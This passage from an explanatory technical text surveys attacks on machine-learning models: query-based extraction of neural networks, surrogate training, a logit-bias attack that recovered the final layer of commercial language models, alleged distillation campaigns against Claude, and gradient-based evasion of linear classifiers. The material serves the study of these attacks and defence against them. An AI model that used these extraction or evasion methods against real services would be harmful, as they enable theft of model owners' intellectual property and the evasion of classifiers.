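Jagielski and colleagues extracted networks with one hidden layer in this way. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the attack to any number of hidden layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They copied a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, in under an hour, and the copy's score differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million. The attack took around 3 million queries, or about 30 per parameter, compared with one per parameter for a linear model that also returns scores.

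Even a perfect attack cannot recover the original parameters, because many sets of parameters compute the same function. In the example, 3 · max(0, x + 2y − 4) equals 1.5 · max(0, 2x + 4y − 8) for every input. In general, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The order of the neurons in a layer is also arbitrary, so a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings. With hard labels, the attack also cannot determine the overall scale of the scores, as with linear models, or any amount added equally to every class's score.

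### Creases in the decision boundary

If the service returns only labels, the label usually stays the same when a neuron switches. The attacker can still detect the switch at the decision boundary, which is also made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches. The first attack of this kind, presented at Asiacrypt 2024, took exponential time and was tested on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues then found a polynomial-time method.

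With three input features, the decision boundary looks like a creased sheet of paper. The attacker finds one point on the sheet by bisecting between two inputs with different labels, finds a second point nearby, and follows the straight line through both. Where the line leaves the sheet, the sheet has bent. To measure the sheet's tilt on each side of the crease, the attacker steps off it along one feature and bisects back to it along another, then repeats this for each remaining feature.

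The two tilts determine the crease, which lies in the plane where the hidden neuron switches. One crease does not determine that plane, because many planes contain the same line, but a second crease from the same neuron does. Creases from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can also sort creases by neuron by checking whether they share a plane.

The attacker cannot compare scores to find the sign, so Carlini and colleagues compare distances. They walk along the boundary in both directions from a crease until they reach a crease caused by a neuron in a later layer. Later neurons tend to change faster on the side where the target neuron is active, so the next crease is usually closer on that side. For the most difficult neuron in their test network, later neurons changed faster on that side at only 59% of the creases examined, so for the middle layers they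 took a vote over at least 1,000 creases per neuron.

The test network classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set with 52% accuracy. It had 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. However, these are not times for a black-box attack, because the program computed the boundary's tilt from the network's own parameters, skipped the work of sorting the creases by neuron, and assumed when attacking each layer that the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The experiment showed that the individual steps work, but not that an outsider could complete the whole attack.

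Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, put the original method of sorting creases at 847 hours for 2,000 creases. They reduced this to about a minute by computing a rough weight direction from each crease and grouping creases whose directions were nearly parallel. Their methods recovered, from labels alone, the weights up to sign for the first two layers of a small digit classifier and for 26 of the 64 neurons in its third layer.

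### Neurons that almost never switch

All of these attacks depend on observing each neuron switch between on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested whether that is realistic in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), reaching test accuracies of 94.7% and 84.8%. They then fed the networks random noise and measured, for each layer, how often the neuron that was least often on was on, and how often the neuron that was least often off was off. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth.

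A neuron's share of the creases is proportional to how often it switches. If a neuron is on for a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it is in different states for two random inputs is 2p(1 − p). For a neuron that is off for one input in a million, this probability is about two in a million. The attacker needs at least two of the neuron's creases, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with depth.

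A copy can safely leave out neurons that are always off, but neurons that are always on are a serious problem because they keep passing information to the next layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, the recovered weights pointed in slightly wrong directions. Beyond a certain point, collecting more creases hardly helped.

They also found a partial remedy. If a neuron is on for every input the attacker tries, max(0, z) is z on those inputs, so the neuron's effect is linear and merges with the weights of the next layer. The attacker can recover the combined effect from creases in that layer. The resulting copy is wrong only on inputs that switch the neuron off. It is not strictly functionally equivalent to the original, but it is as good as an exact copy for almost any practical purpose.

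### A trained network copied from its labels

The same researchers later completed every step on trained networks using only labels. The main advance in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) is a way to find the signs without further queries. A neuron's weights contribute to the tilt of the decision boundary only on the side of a crease where the neuron is on. The attacker already has the tilts on both sides, measures how closely each lines up with the neuron's weights, and checks which side's alignment varies more from crease to crease. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 creases per neuron and error-free measurements, this method got 506 of 510 signs right. Walking along the boundary from the same creases got 337 right.

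The networks they copied from start to finish were much smaller. Each had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, in which each pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve, so they don't directly show how often the copies agree with the targets on real images. High agreement on noise can also be easy if the target gives most noise the same label. The recovered weights are better evidence. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron that was on for more than 1% of noise inputs, and after rescaling, each hidden neuron's weights were within 0.00001 of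 the originals. They found no always-on neurons in these networks, so the results don't show whether the attack could handle such neurons in a deeper network.

The attack needed an enormous number of queries for networks of about 14,000 parameters. It used around 265,000 queries for each crease, and it collected 20 times as many creases for the six-layer networks as for the four-layer ones. Copying the four-layer digit network would cost more than half a million dollars at the price per query that Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon.

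For comparison, Tramèr and colleagues needed 100 queries per parameter to copy multi-class linear models from labels. A linear classifier with 784 inputs and ten classes has 7,850 parameters, so copying it would take around 785,000 queries. The four-layer network took nearly 7,000 times as many. Tramèr and colleagues aimed only for high fidelity rather than an exact copy, but a gap this large still supports the claim that complex models are harder to copy exactly.

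### How realistic the assumptions are

Ito and colleagues assume that the target is a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. They also assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and gets answers computed at high precision.

Keeping the architecture secret does not seem to help much, since Shen and colleagues recover it layer by layer from raw scores. If the attacker assumes that a layer has 20 neurons when it has 16, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly four zeros, which shows that the guess was wrong.

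*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in an image. Each recovered neuron has non-zero weights only for the patch of the image it takes as input. The shape and spacing of these patches reveal the kernel's size and how far it moves at each step. Liu, Ma and colleagues report recovering the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, from scores as well as from labels.

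Sharing weights can even make a network easier to copy. Creases from different positions in the image all carry information about the same kernel, so Chen and colleagues combined them. They recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, in under 13 hours, using about 2.1 billion queries that returned only labels.

Unrestricted inputs and high precision are harder for the attacks to do without. An ordinary image has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so a bisection along one pixel runs out of new values after eight steps. The attacks must locate the boundary far more precisely than that to measure its tilt. Liu and colleagues mention existing work on extraction from scores at finite precision, but a service that accepts only ordinary image files and returns only labels would still be a much harder target than the networks in these experiments.

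### Networks that nobody can copy efficiently

There are also networks that no attacker could copy exactly with a realistic number of queries. Three ReLUs are enough to make a function of one feature that is zero everywhere except for a bump in a narrow window:

b(x) = max(0, x − a) − 2 · max(0, x − a − h) + max(0, x − a − 2h)

The bump lies between a and a + 2h and reaches a height of h. Suppose each of k features has its own bump, and a final neuron takes the bumps as input and computes max(0, b₁ + … + b_k − (k − 1)h). This neuron is on only if every feature is inside its bump's window. With ten features and windows that each cover a hundredth of the range, the neuron is off on all but one part in 10²⁰ of the input space, so an attacker who doesn't know where the windows are will see only zeros.

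Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for some small ReLU networks, the number of queries needed to make a functionally equivalent copy grows exponentially with the network's width. But these networks return zero for almost every input, so an attacker might be satisfied with a copy that always returns zero. Lowd and Meek's hardness proof for linear filters has the same limitation.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka, 2022) proves a stronger result that also rules out good approximate copies. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers can compute such a function. Therefore, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every network of that depth from queries,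 even if the copy only has to be roughly right on average over Gaussian inputs.

By contrast, Shen and colleagues credit Daniely and Granot with a method that recovers any network with a single hidden layer, so the difficulty begins at some greater depth. The hardness proofs concern the worst possible weights, however, and training on photographs is very unlikely to produce a pseudorandom function. Carlini and colleagues likewise acknowledge that somebody could build a network to resist their attack, but they don't expect normal training to produce one. Still, nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to copy in general, and ordinary training does produce neurons that almost never switch, which are an obstacle to copying.

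### The last layer of a language model

Language models are far larger than any of these networks, but part of one can be as easy to copy as a linear model. To choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a list of h internal numbers. Its last layer multiplies them by a matrix W to produce a score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. V is typically much larger than h. No ReLU follows this step, so every list of logits the model can produce is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W.

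*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by another group led by Nicholas Carlini, used this fact against commercial services. The attacker sends more than h different prompts and stacks the lists of logits into a table. The table never contains more than h independent lists, however many prompts the attacker sends, so counting them reveals h. The same calculation gives W up to an unknown invertible h × h matrix. The attacker cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the owner could multiply W by such a matrix and undo the change in the previous layer without altering any answer.

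OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The attackers used this bias to raise a few tokens at a time to the top of the list, read their values and subtracted the bias, until they had covered the whole vocabulary. For less than 20 dollars, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. The attack does not recover the layers before W, which are not linear and contain most of a large model's parameters.

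OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response to make the attack harder. Hiding the log probabilities does not fully prevent it if customers can still set a bias. The group described a slower version in which the attacker sees only the chosen token and uses binary search to find the bias at which the choice changes.

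## Does a complex model resist approximate copying?

Attackers can copy a large network approximately with relatively few queries. Ito and colleagues needed billions of queries to copy networks of about 14,000 parameters almost exactly, but other attackers have used fewer than 50,000 queries to make useful copies of image classifiers with 21 million parameters.

Surrogate training is ordinary supervised learning in which the target model, rather than a person, labels the data. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, and almost half use surrogate training to attack image classifiers.

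Approximately copying a model with more parameters does not necessarily take more queries. An exact attack has to find every neuron, but a surrogate only has to match the target's answers on the inputs that matter to the attacker. Suppose the bank replaces its linear loan filter with a network of a million parameters, and the two agree on 97 of every 100 real applicants. A linear surrogate with four parameters can then reach 97% fidelity on real applicants. The network's extra complexity changes the decision only for the other three applicants and for applications that nobody would send.

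### Three classifiers of different sizes

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested how much the target's size matters. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. SimpleNet has about 5 million parameters and classified 91.76% of the test images correctly. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million parameters each. One started from random weights and reached 93.61%. The other started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and reached 97.14%. All three returned only hard labels.

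The team attacked each target in 180 configurations, combining three surrogate architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The table shows fidelity on test images when the attacker queried randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-34 surrogate that also started from ImageNet weights:

| Target | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
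|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 80.01% | 86.26% | 89.69% | 91.32% | 91.95% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 78.74% | 87.24% | 90.51% | 92.39% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 81.79% | 90.91% | 92.73% | 95.16% | 96.84% |

With 5,000 or more queries, the copies of both large targets were more faithful than the copies of the small one. Even the largest budget was only about one query per 470 parameters of a ResNet-34, whereas equation solving on a linear model takes one query per parameter.

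The choice of surrogate mattered much more at small query budgets. With 1,000 queries against the SimpleNet target, a SimpleNet surrogate without pre-training reached only 50.39% fidelity, about 30 points less than the pre-trained ResNet-34.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that better-performing targets are easier to copy faithfully, because surrogates learn a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. For surrogates with the same architecture as their targets, trained on 45,000 queries, they measured the two separately:

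| Target | Correct answers reproduced | Mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 98.18% | 51.40% |

If a is the target's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the surrogate reproduces and m the share of its mistakes, then

fidelity = a × c + (1 − a) × m

For the pre-trained ResNet-34, this gives 0.9714 × 0.9818 + 0.0286 × 0.5140, or 96.84%. If c is larger than m and both stay fixed, a more accurate target gives higher fidelity. Fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy. The ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of test images, slightly more than the 91.76% that SimpleNet got right.

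That surrogate was also more accurate than its target, classifying 96.29% of test images correctly. This may be because the attacker's CIFAR-10 images came from the data set SimpleNet was trained on, and networks usually label their own training images almost perfectly. The surrogate would then have been trained on few of SimpleNet's mistakes. When the attacker used CINIC-10, a similar but harder collection of photographs, a ResNet-18 surrogate of SimpleNet was only 87.59% accurate.

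### Is it the task rather than the model?

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks by the complexity of the task rather than the target model. The owner may have chosen a network with far more capacity than the task needs, and the attacker can do well with a smaller one. They therefore count queries per training example instead of queries per parameter. They also recommend choosing a surrogate to suit the attacker's data. For example, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate copied all three targets better than the larger ResNet-34 did, but the ResNet-34 did better with 45,000.

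The argument is plausible, but this experiment cannot show whether it is correct. All three targets solve the same task, so the results don't show how the effort needed to copy a model changes when the task gets harder. With only three targets, it is also hard to separate the effects of size and accuracy from those of pre-training. The most accurate target started from ImageNet weights, and so did the surrogates that copied it best.

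The order changes when surrogates are not pre-trained. When the attacker trained a SimpleNet surrogate on CIFAR-10 images, the most accurate target had the lowest fidelity of the three at every budget. At 45,000 queries, its fidelity was 90.33%, compared with 90.61% for the SimpleNet target and 91.41% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

The attacker's images can also reverse the order. Oliynyk and colleagues generated artificial photographs with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used them to train surrogates that started from a pre-trained ResNet-18. With 10,000 or more queries, these surrogates copied the most accurate target worst. At 45,000 queries, fidelity was 74.00% for that target and 78.78% for SimpleNet. A SimpleNet surrogate reached only 51.01% on the most accurate target and 68.35% on the SimpleNet target. Better models are therefore easier to copy when the attacker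 has suitable images and a suitable starting model, but not in general.

Attackers can also overestimate the accuracy of such copies. After 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18 surrogates correctly classified more than 93% of artificial validation images but only about 66% of the real test images. An attacker without real photographs could not easily notice the difference.

### The attacker's data and the target's answers

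Knockoff Nets is an extraction attack that doesn't require knowing what the target model is used for. The attacker sends the target a large, varied collection of photographs and fine-tunes a pre-trained network on the probabilities it returns. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) re-evaluated the attack on five pre-trained ResNet-34 targets, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The surrogates reached 75% to 97% of their targets' accuracy.

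The attack worked much less well against smaller networks trained from scratch. Atli and colleagues tried two surrogate architectures, ResNet-34 and VGG16, both pre-trained:

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
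| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The simpler networks were harder to copy, which is the opposite of what the common claim predicts. This does not show that small networks resist copying, because these networks were also less accurate and shared no pre-training with the surrogates. Unrelated photographs may reveal less about a network trained only on traffic signs.

Less detailed answers also limited the attack. In a separate experiment, Atli and colleagues compared surrogates trained on full probabilities with surrogates trained on hard labels:

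| Target's task | Classes | Surrogate's accuracy, probabilities | Surrogate's accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the damage to the number of classes, because one label out of 200 contains much less information than 200 probabilities. That fits the bird classifier, but they also describe the loss on tasks with fewer classes as low or zero, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 17.5 points.

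Poorly chosen query images gave even worse results. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four targets with retina scans, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet photographs, the CIFAR-10 surrogate was least accurate on horses and deer, classes that the target had assigned to relatively few queries.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found that access to relevant data matters more than any other part of the attack. Their attackers queried the target only with a random share of its own training data. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another:

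| Target | Target's accuracy | Surrogate with 10% of the training data | Surrogate with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.54% | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| Sentence pairs | 83.64% | 77.85% | 81.94% |

Shafran and colleagues then trained surrogates on the same inputs using the target's probabilities, its hard labels or the true labels. All three gave nearly the same accuracy, and training was no faster with the target's answers. They conclude that for an attacker with good data, the target is only a source of labels. As in the Oliynyk experiments, the queries were training examples, which the target probably labelled with few errors, so the test favoured this conclusion.

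Shafran and colleagues' result is compatible with the large effect of hard labels in the Knockoff Nets experiments. When they gave attackers little relevant data and let them add inputs from elsewhere, probabilities had some advantage over hard labels. If the target identifies bird species, an attacker with photographs of birds can learn from the species names alone, but for an attacker with photographs of furniture, the names are close to useless. A full list of probabilities still gives that attacker some information about how the target compares species.

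The value of a copied model also depends on what the attacker would otherwise pay. Shafran and colleagues estimate that human labels for CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost $2,400, or 4 cents an image. Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon about a hundredth of a cent per query, and at that price, labelling each image with one query to the target would cost about $6. But attackers without relevant images may need many more queries. One data-free attack, which trains a generator to make images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, used 20 million queries. At the same price, these would cost about $2,000, eliminating most of the saving.

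Other attackers without real images have used fewer queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reached a fidelity of 75.61% to 78.55% with 10,000 artificial images, using the surrogate to help choose the queries.

### Copying a language model through its text

The same method works on language models, where it is usually called distillation. The attacker sends prompts to the target, called the teacher, and collects its answers. A second model, the student, then learns to predict each token of those answers from the prompt and the tokens before it. Each token is in effect a hard label, so a 500-token answer provides 500 labels. The student is usually already a capable language model before this training, and the attacker wants to improve it on certain tasks, not to make it write the same sentences as the teacher.

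Distillation recovers none of the teacher's weights, unlike the attack on a language model's last layer. The student can be much smaller than the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Early copies of ChatGPT picked up its style more than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on more targeted tests the students closed little or none of the gap between their starting model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the data covered heavily.

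The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 were much larger. It accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives Anthropic's breakdown: more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

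Anthropic accused seven laboratories in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports these figures from its account:

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
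| Zhipu | June and July | More than 3.4 million |

The alleged methods would address the problems that limit attacks on image classifiers. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. A student model trained on this reasoning gets far more detail than one trained on answers alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. If so, they obtained the kind of prompts their models would have to handle.

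The evidence for these claims varies. Anthropic can count the requests its service receives, but outsiders cannot check the count. It has to infer who sent them, and said in February that it did so from request metadata, internet addresses and other technical traces. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used the text to train three versions of its Qwen models, but how the text was used is even harder to observe from outside. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) appeared. Anthropic has an interest in the matter as a competitor, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that it has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI.

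The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that distillation had significantly shortened development times and reduced training costs. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These official allegations don't measure how much a student model learned.

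To measure that, somebody would have to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. Gudibande and colleagues compared their students with the models they started from, but used far less data than the 2026 accusations describe. Even at 100 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain about 15 billion tokens, 100 times as many as their largest data set. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that today's students learn only style. The exchange counts are equally weak evidence that a student matches Claude, since they measure how much text somebody collected, not how much it improved the student.

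### When complexity does raise the cost

Complexity can slow an attacker who doesn't know which inputs matter. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. Real inputs occur only between x = 20 and x = 80. An attacker who knows the form of the boundary can recover it from two points, which may lie outside that range. If the owner adds a different line on each side of the range, the attacker needs at least six points. With two extra lines on each side, the attacker needs at least ten. The model treats real inputs as before, so an attacker who knows the range can ignore the extra lines and still needs only two points.

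They tested the idea on the CIFAR-10 classifier and the sentence model by returning plausible but false answers whenever the original model had low confidence. Copies made mainly from unrelated inputs became less accurate. Many were no better than copies made from only the attacker's few relevant examples, and some were worse. The effect was weaker when attackers queried the sentence model with text from Wikipedia, which resembles the real inputs.

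A complicated boundary is harder for an attacker to ignore when it lies among the real inputs. Telling 200 species of bird apart requires many fine distinctions, and an attacker has to learn them whatever architecture the target uses. This complexity comes from the task, so a smaller target that solved it equally well would need the same distinctions.

Copying a target's mistakes, perhaps to plan an evasion attack, is harder than stealing a model that performs well, but the target's size is a poor guide to how hard it is. In the Oliynyk experiments, the two ResNet-34 targets had the same number of parameters, yet the surrogate reproduced 51% of one target's mistakes and only 21% of the other's.

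## How does a linear model behave under a gradient-based attack?

An attacker who knows a linear model's weights can compute the best evasion in one step. The owner can use the same calculation to find exactly how much each input can change before the model's prediction changes, which may be very little.

### The distance to the boundary

Take the three-feature model from the extraction example, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = −1. The input x = (1, 0, 0) has a score of 1. If an attacker adds a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃), the score becomes

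w·(x + δ) + b = 1 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃

To reach the decision boundary, the attacker has to lower the score by 1. If the budget limits how much any one feature can change, the attacker should change all three features by the same amount t, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 2t + t + 0.5t = 3.5t, so t must be 1/3.5, or about 0.286.

If the budget caps the total absolute change instead, the attacker should change only the first feature, which has the largest weight. Lowering it by 0.5 is enough. If the budget caps the Euclidean length, the change should run parallel to w, because any movement perpendicular to w adds length without affecting the score.

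| Distance | Size of w that counts | Cheapest change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞) | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | (−0.286, +0.286, −0.286) | 0.286 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29 | (−0.381, +0.190, −0.095) | 0.436 |
| Total absolute change (L1) | 2 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

All three margins come from one formula, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves for this whole family of distances:

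margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the most that an input change of size 1 can alter the score. If size is measured by the largest change to any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If it is measured by the total absolute change, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. If it is measured by Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w.

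### Why one step is enough

With y = +1 for the positive class and y = −1 for the negative class, the usual loss for logistic regression is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))). Its input gradient is

∇ₓL = −y · s · w, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(y(w·x + b)))

Here s is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. It varies with the input but is always positive, so it affects only the length of the gradient. At (1, 0, 0), s is 0.27 and the gradient is (−0.54, 0.27, −0.13). At (3, 0, 0), where the score is 5, the gradient is about 40 times shorter but points in the same direction.

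The fast gradient sign method therefore makes the same change, (−ε, +ε, −ε), at both inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the method, points out that for logistic regression this is exactly the most damaging change possible. Iterating does not strengthen the attack, because ten steps of 0.0286 lead to the same point as one step of 0.286, and the projection cancels any movement beyond the budget.

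The same change works on every input of a class, and to some extent on other linear models. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) considers all linear classifiers that get every point in a training set right. One of these has the largest margin on the training set, and its weight vector w° gives a direction that pushes every training point towards the boundary of all the others. The reason is that w° is a weighted sum of training points, w° = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier in the group, with weights v and constant c,

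v·w° = Σ αᵢyᵢ(v·xᵢ + c)

The classifier gets every point right, so every yᵢ(v·xᵢ + c) is positive, which makes v·w° positive. Moving a positive input against w° therefore lowers its score under v as well, although it may have to move a different distance.

With more than two classes, the gradient of the loss mixes the weights of several classes, and the mixture changes with the input, so a single sign step may miss the best attack. The attacker can still find it by treating the difference between each rival class's score and the current class's score as a two-class linear model. For ten digits, this means applying the margin formula nine times.

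Because a linear model is predictable, its owner can measure its robustness without running any attacks. Under a cap on the largest single change, the refused loan applicant with a score of −14 has a margin of 14/6, or about 2.33, so the bank knows that no combination of smaller changes will get the application approved. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a margin above ε is its exact accuracy against the best possible attacker with budget ε. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the corresponding bound for linear models a classic result. Computing the worst case is intractable for classifiers in general, so the paper gives only an upper limit on the damage.

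A gradient attack on a linear model can still fail if the model is so confident that s is tiny and the computer rounds it to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The attacker can avoid this by using the gradient of the score, which is w.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. No single feature matters much. If an attacker changes each feature by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction, each change shifts the score by only 0.0001, but together they shift it by

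10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

An input with a score of 1 therefore has a margin of only 0.01 when the limit is on the largest change to any one feature. Random noise of the same size would be nearly harmless. If each feature moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift an attack of that size can cause.

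Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial inputs on this calculation. With n features, an average absolute weight of m and a change of ε to each feature, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. Many image files store each pixel in steps of 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should arguably ignore smaller changes. A linear model with enough pixels cannot, because it adds them all up.

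"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests a gradient-based attack on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, using 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images, and 99% after one sign step with ε = 0.25. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel in these images is close to either black or white.

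Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers use components that behave almost linearly, such as the ReLU, because they make networks easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an input, one step along the sign of its gradient should fool it. A step of ε = 0.25 fooled a network on 89.4% of digit images.

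The linear explanation also accounts for why different models make the same mistakes. If training on the same task gives models similar weights, a change to the input that lines up with one model's weights should line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial inputs for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

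### Objections to the linear explanation

A shift of 1 in the score matters only if the scores are small, and adding features can also make the scores larger. Suppose that in the 10,000-feature model the two classes differ by 0.5 on every feature, always in the direction of the weight. Their scores then differ by 50, and a shift of 1 rarely changes a decision. If the classes differ on only 100 features, their scores differ by 0.5, and the same attack easily moves an input from one class to the other. The other 9,900 features don't help distinguish the classes, but the attacker can still change them to shift the score.

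Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accordingly argue that linearity is not sufficient. The boundary must also lie close to the data, which happens when it tilts. Two features are enough to show this. Let all positive examples lie at (1, 0) and all negative ones at (−1, 0), and compare two classifiers:

| Score | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (−1, 0) | Euclidean margin |
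|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0.0995 |

Both classifiers label the data perfectly and give identical scores. In the second, the weight on x₂ tilts the boundary until it runs almost along the line through the data, so an attacker can cross it by changing x₂ by 0.1. Tanay and Griffin show that tilting can make adversarial inputs arbitrarily strong without affecting classification performance. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) also uses a two-dimensional problem to argue that adversarial inputs come from a boundary close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions.

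These objections do not invalidate the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues. Tiny changes can add up across many features, but the weights and the data determine whether the total is large enough to matter.

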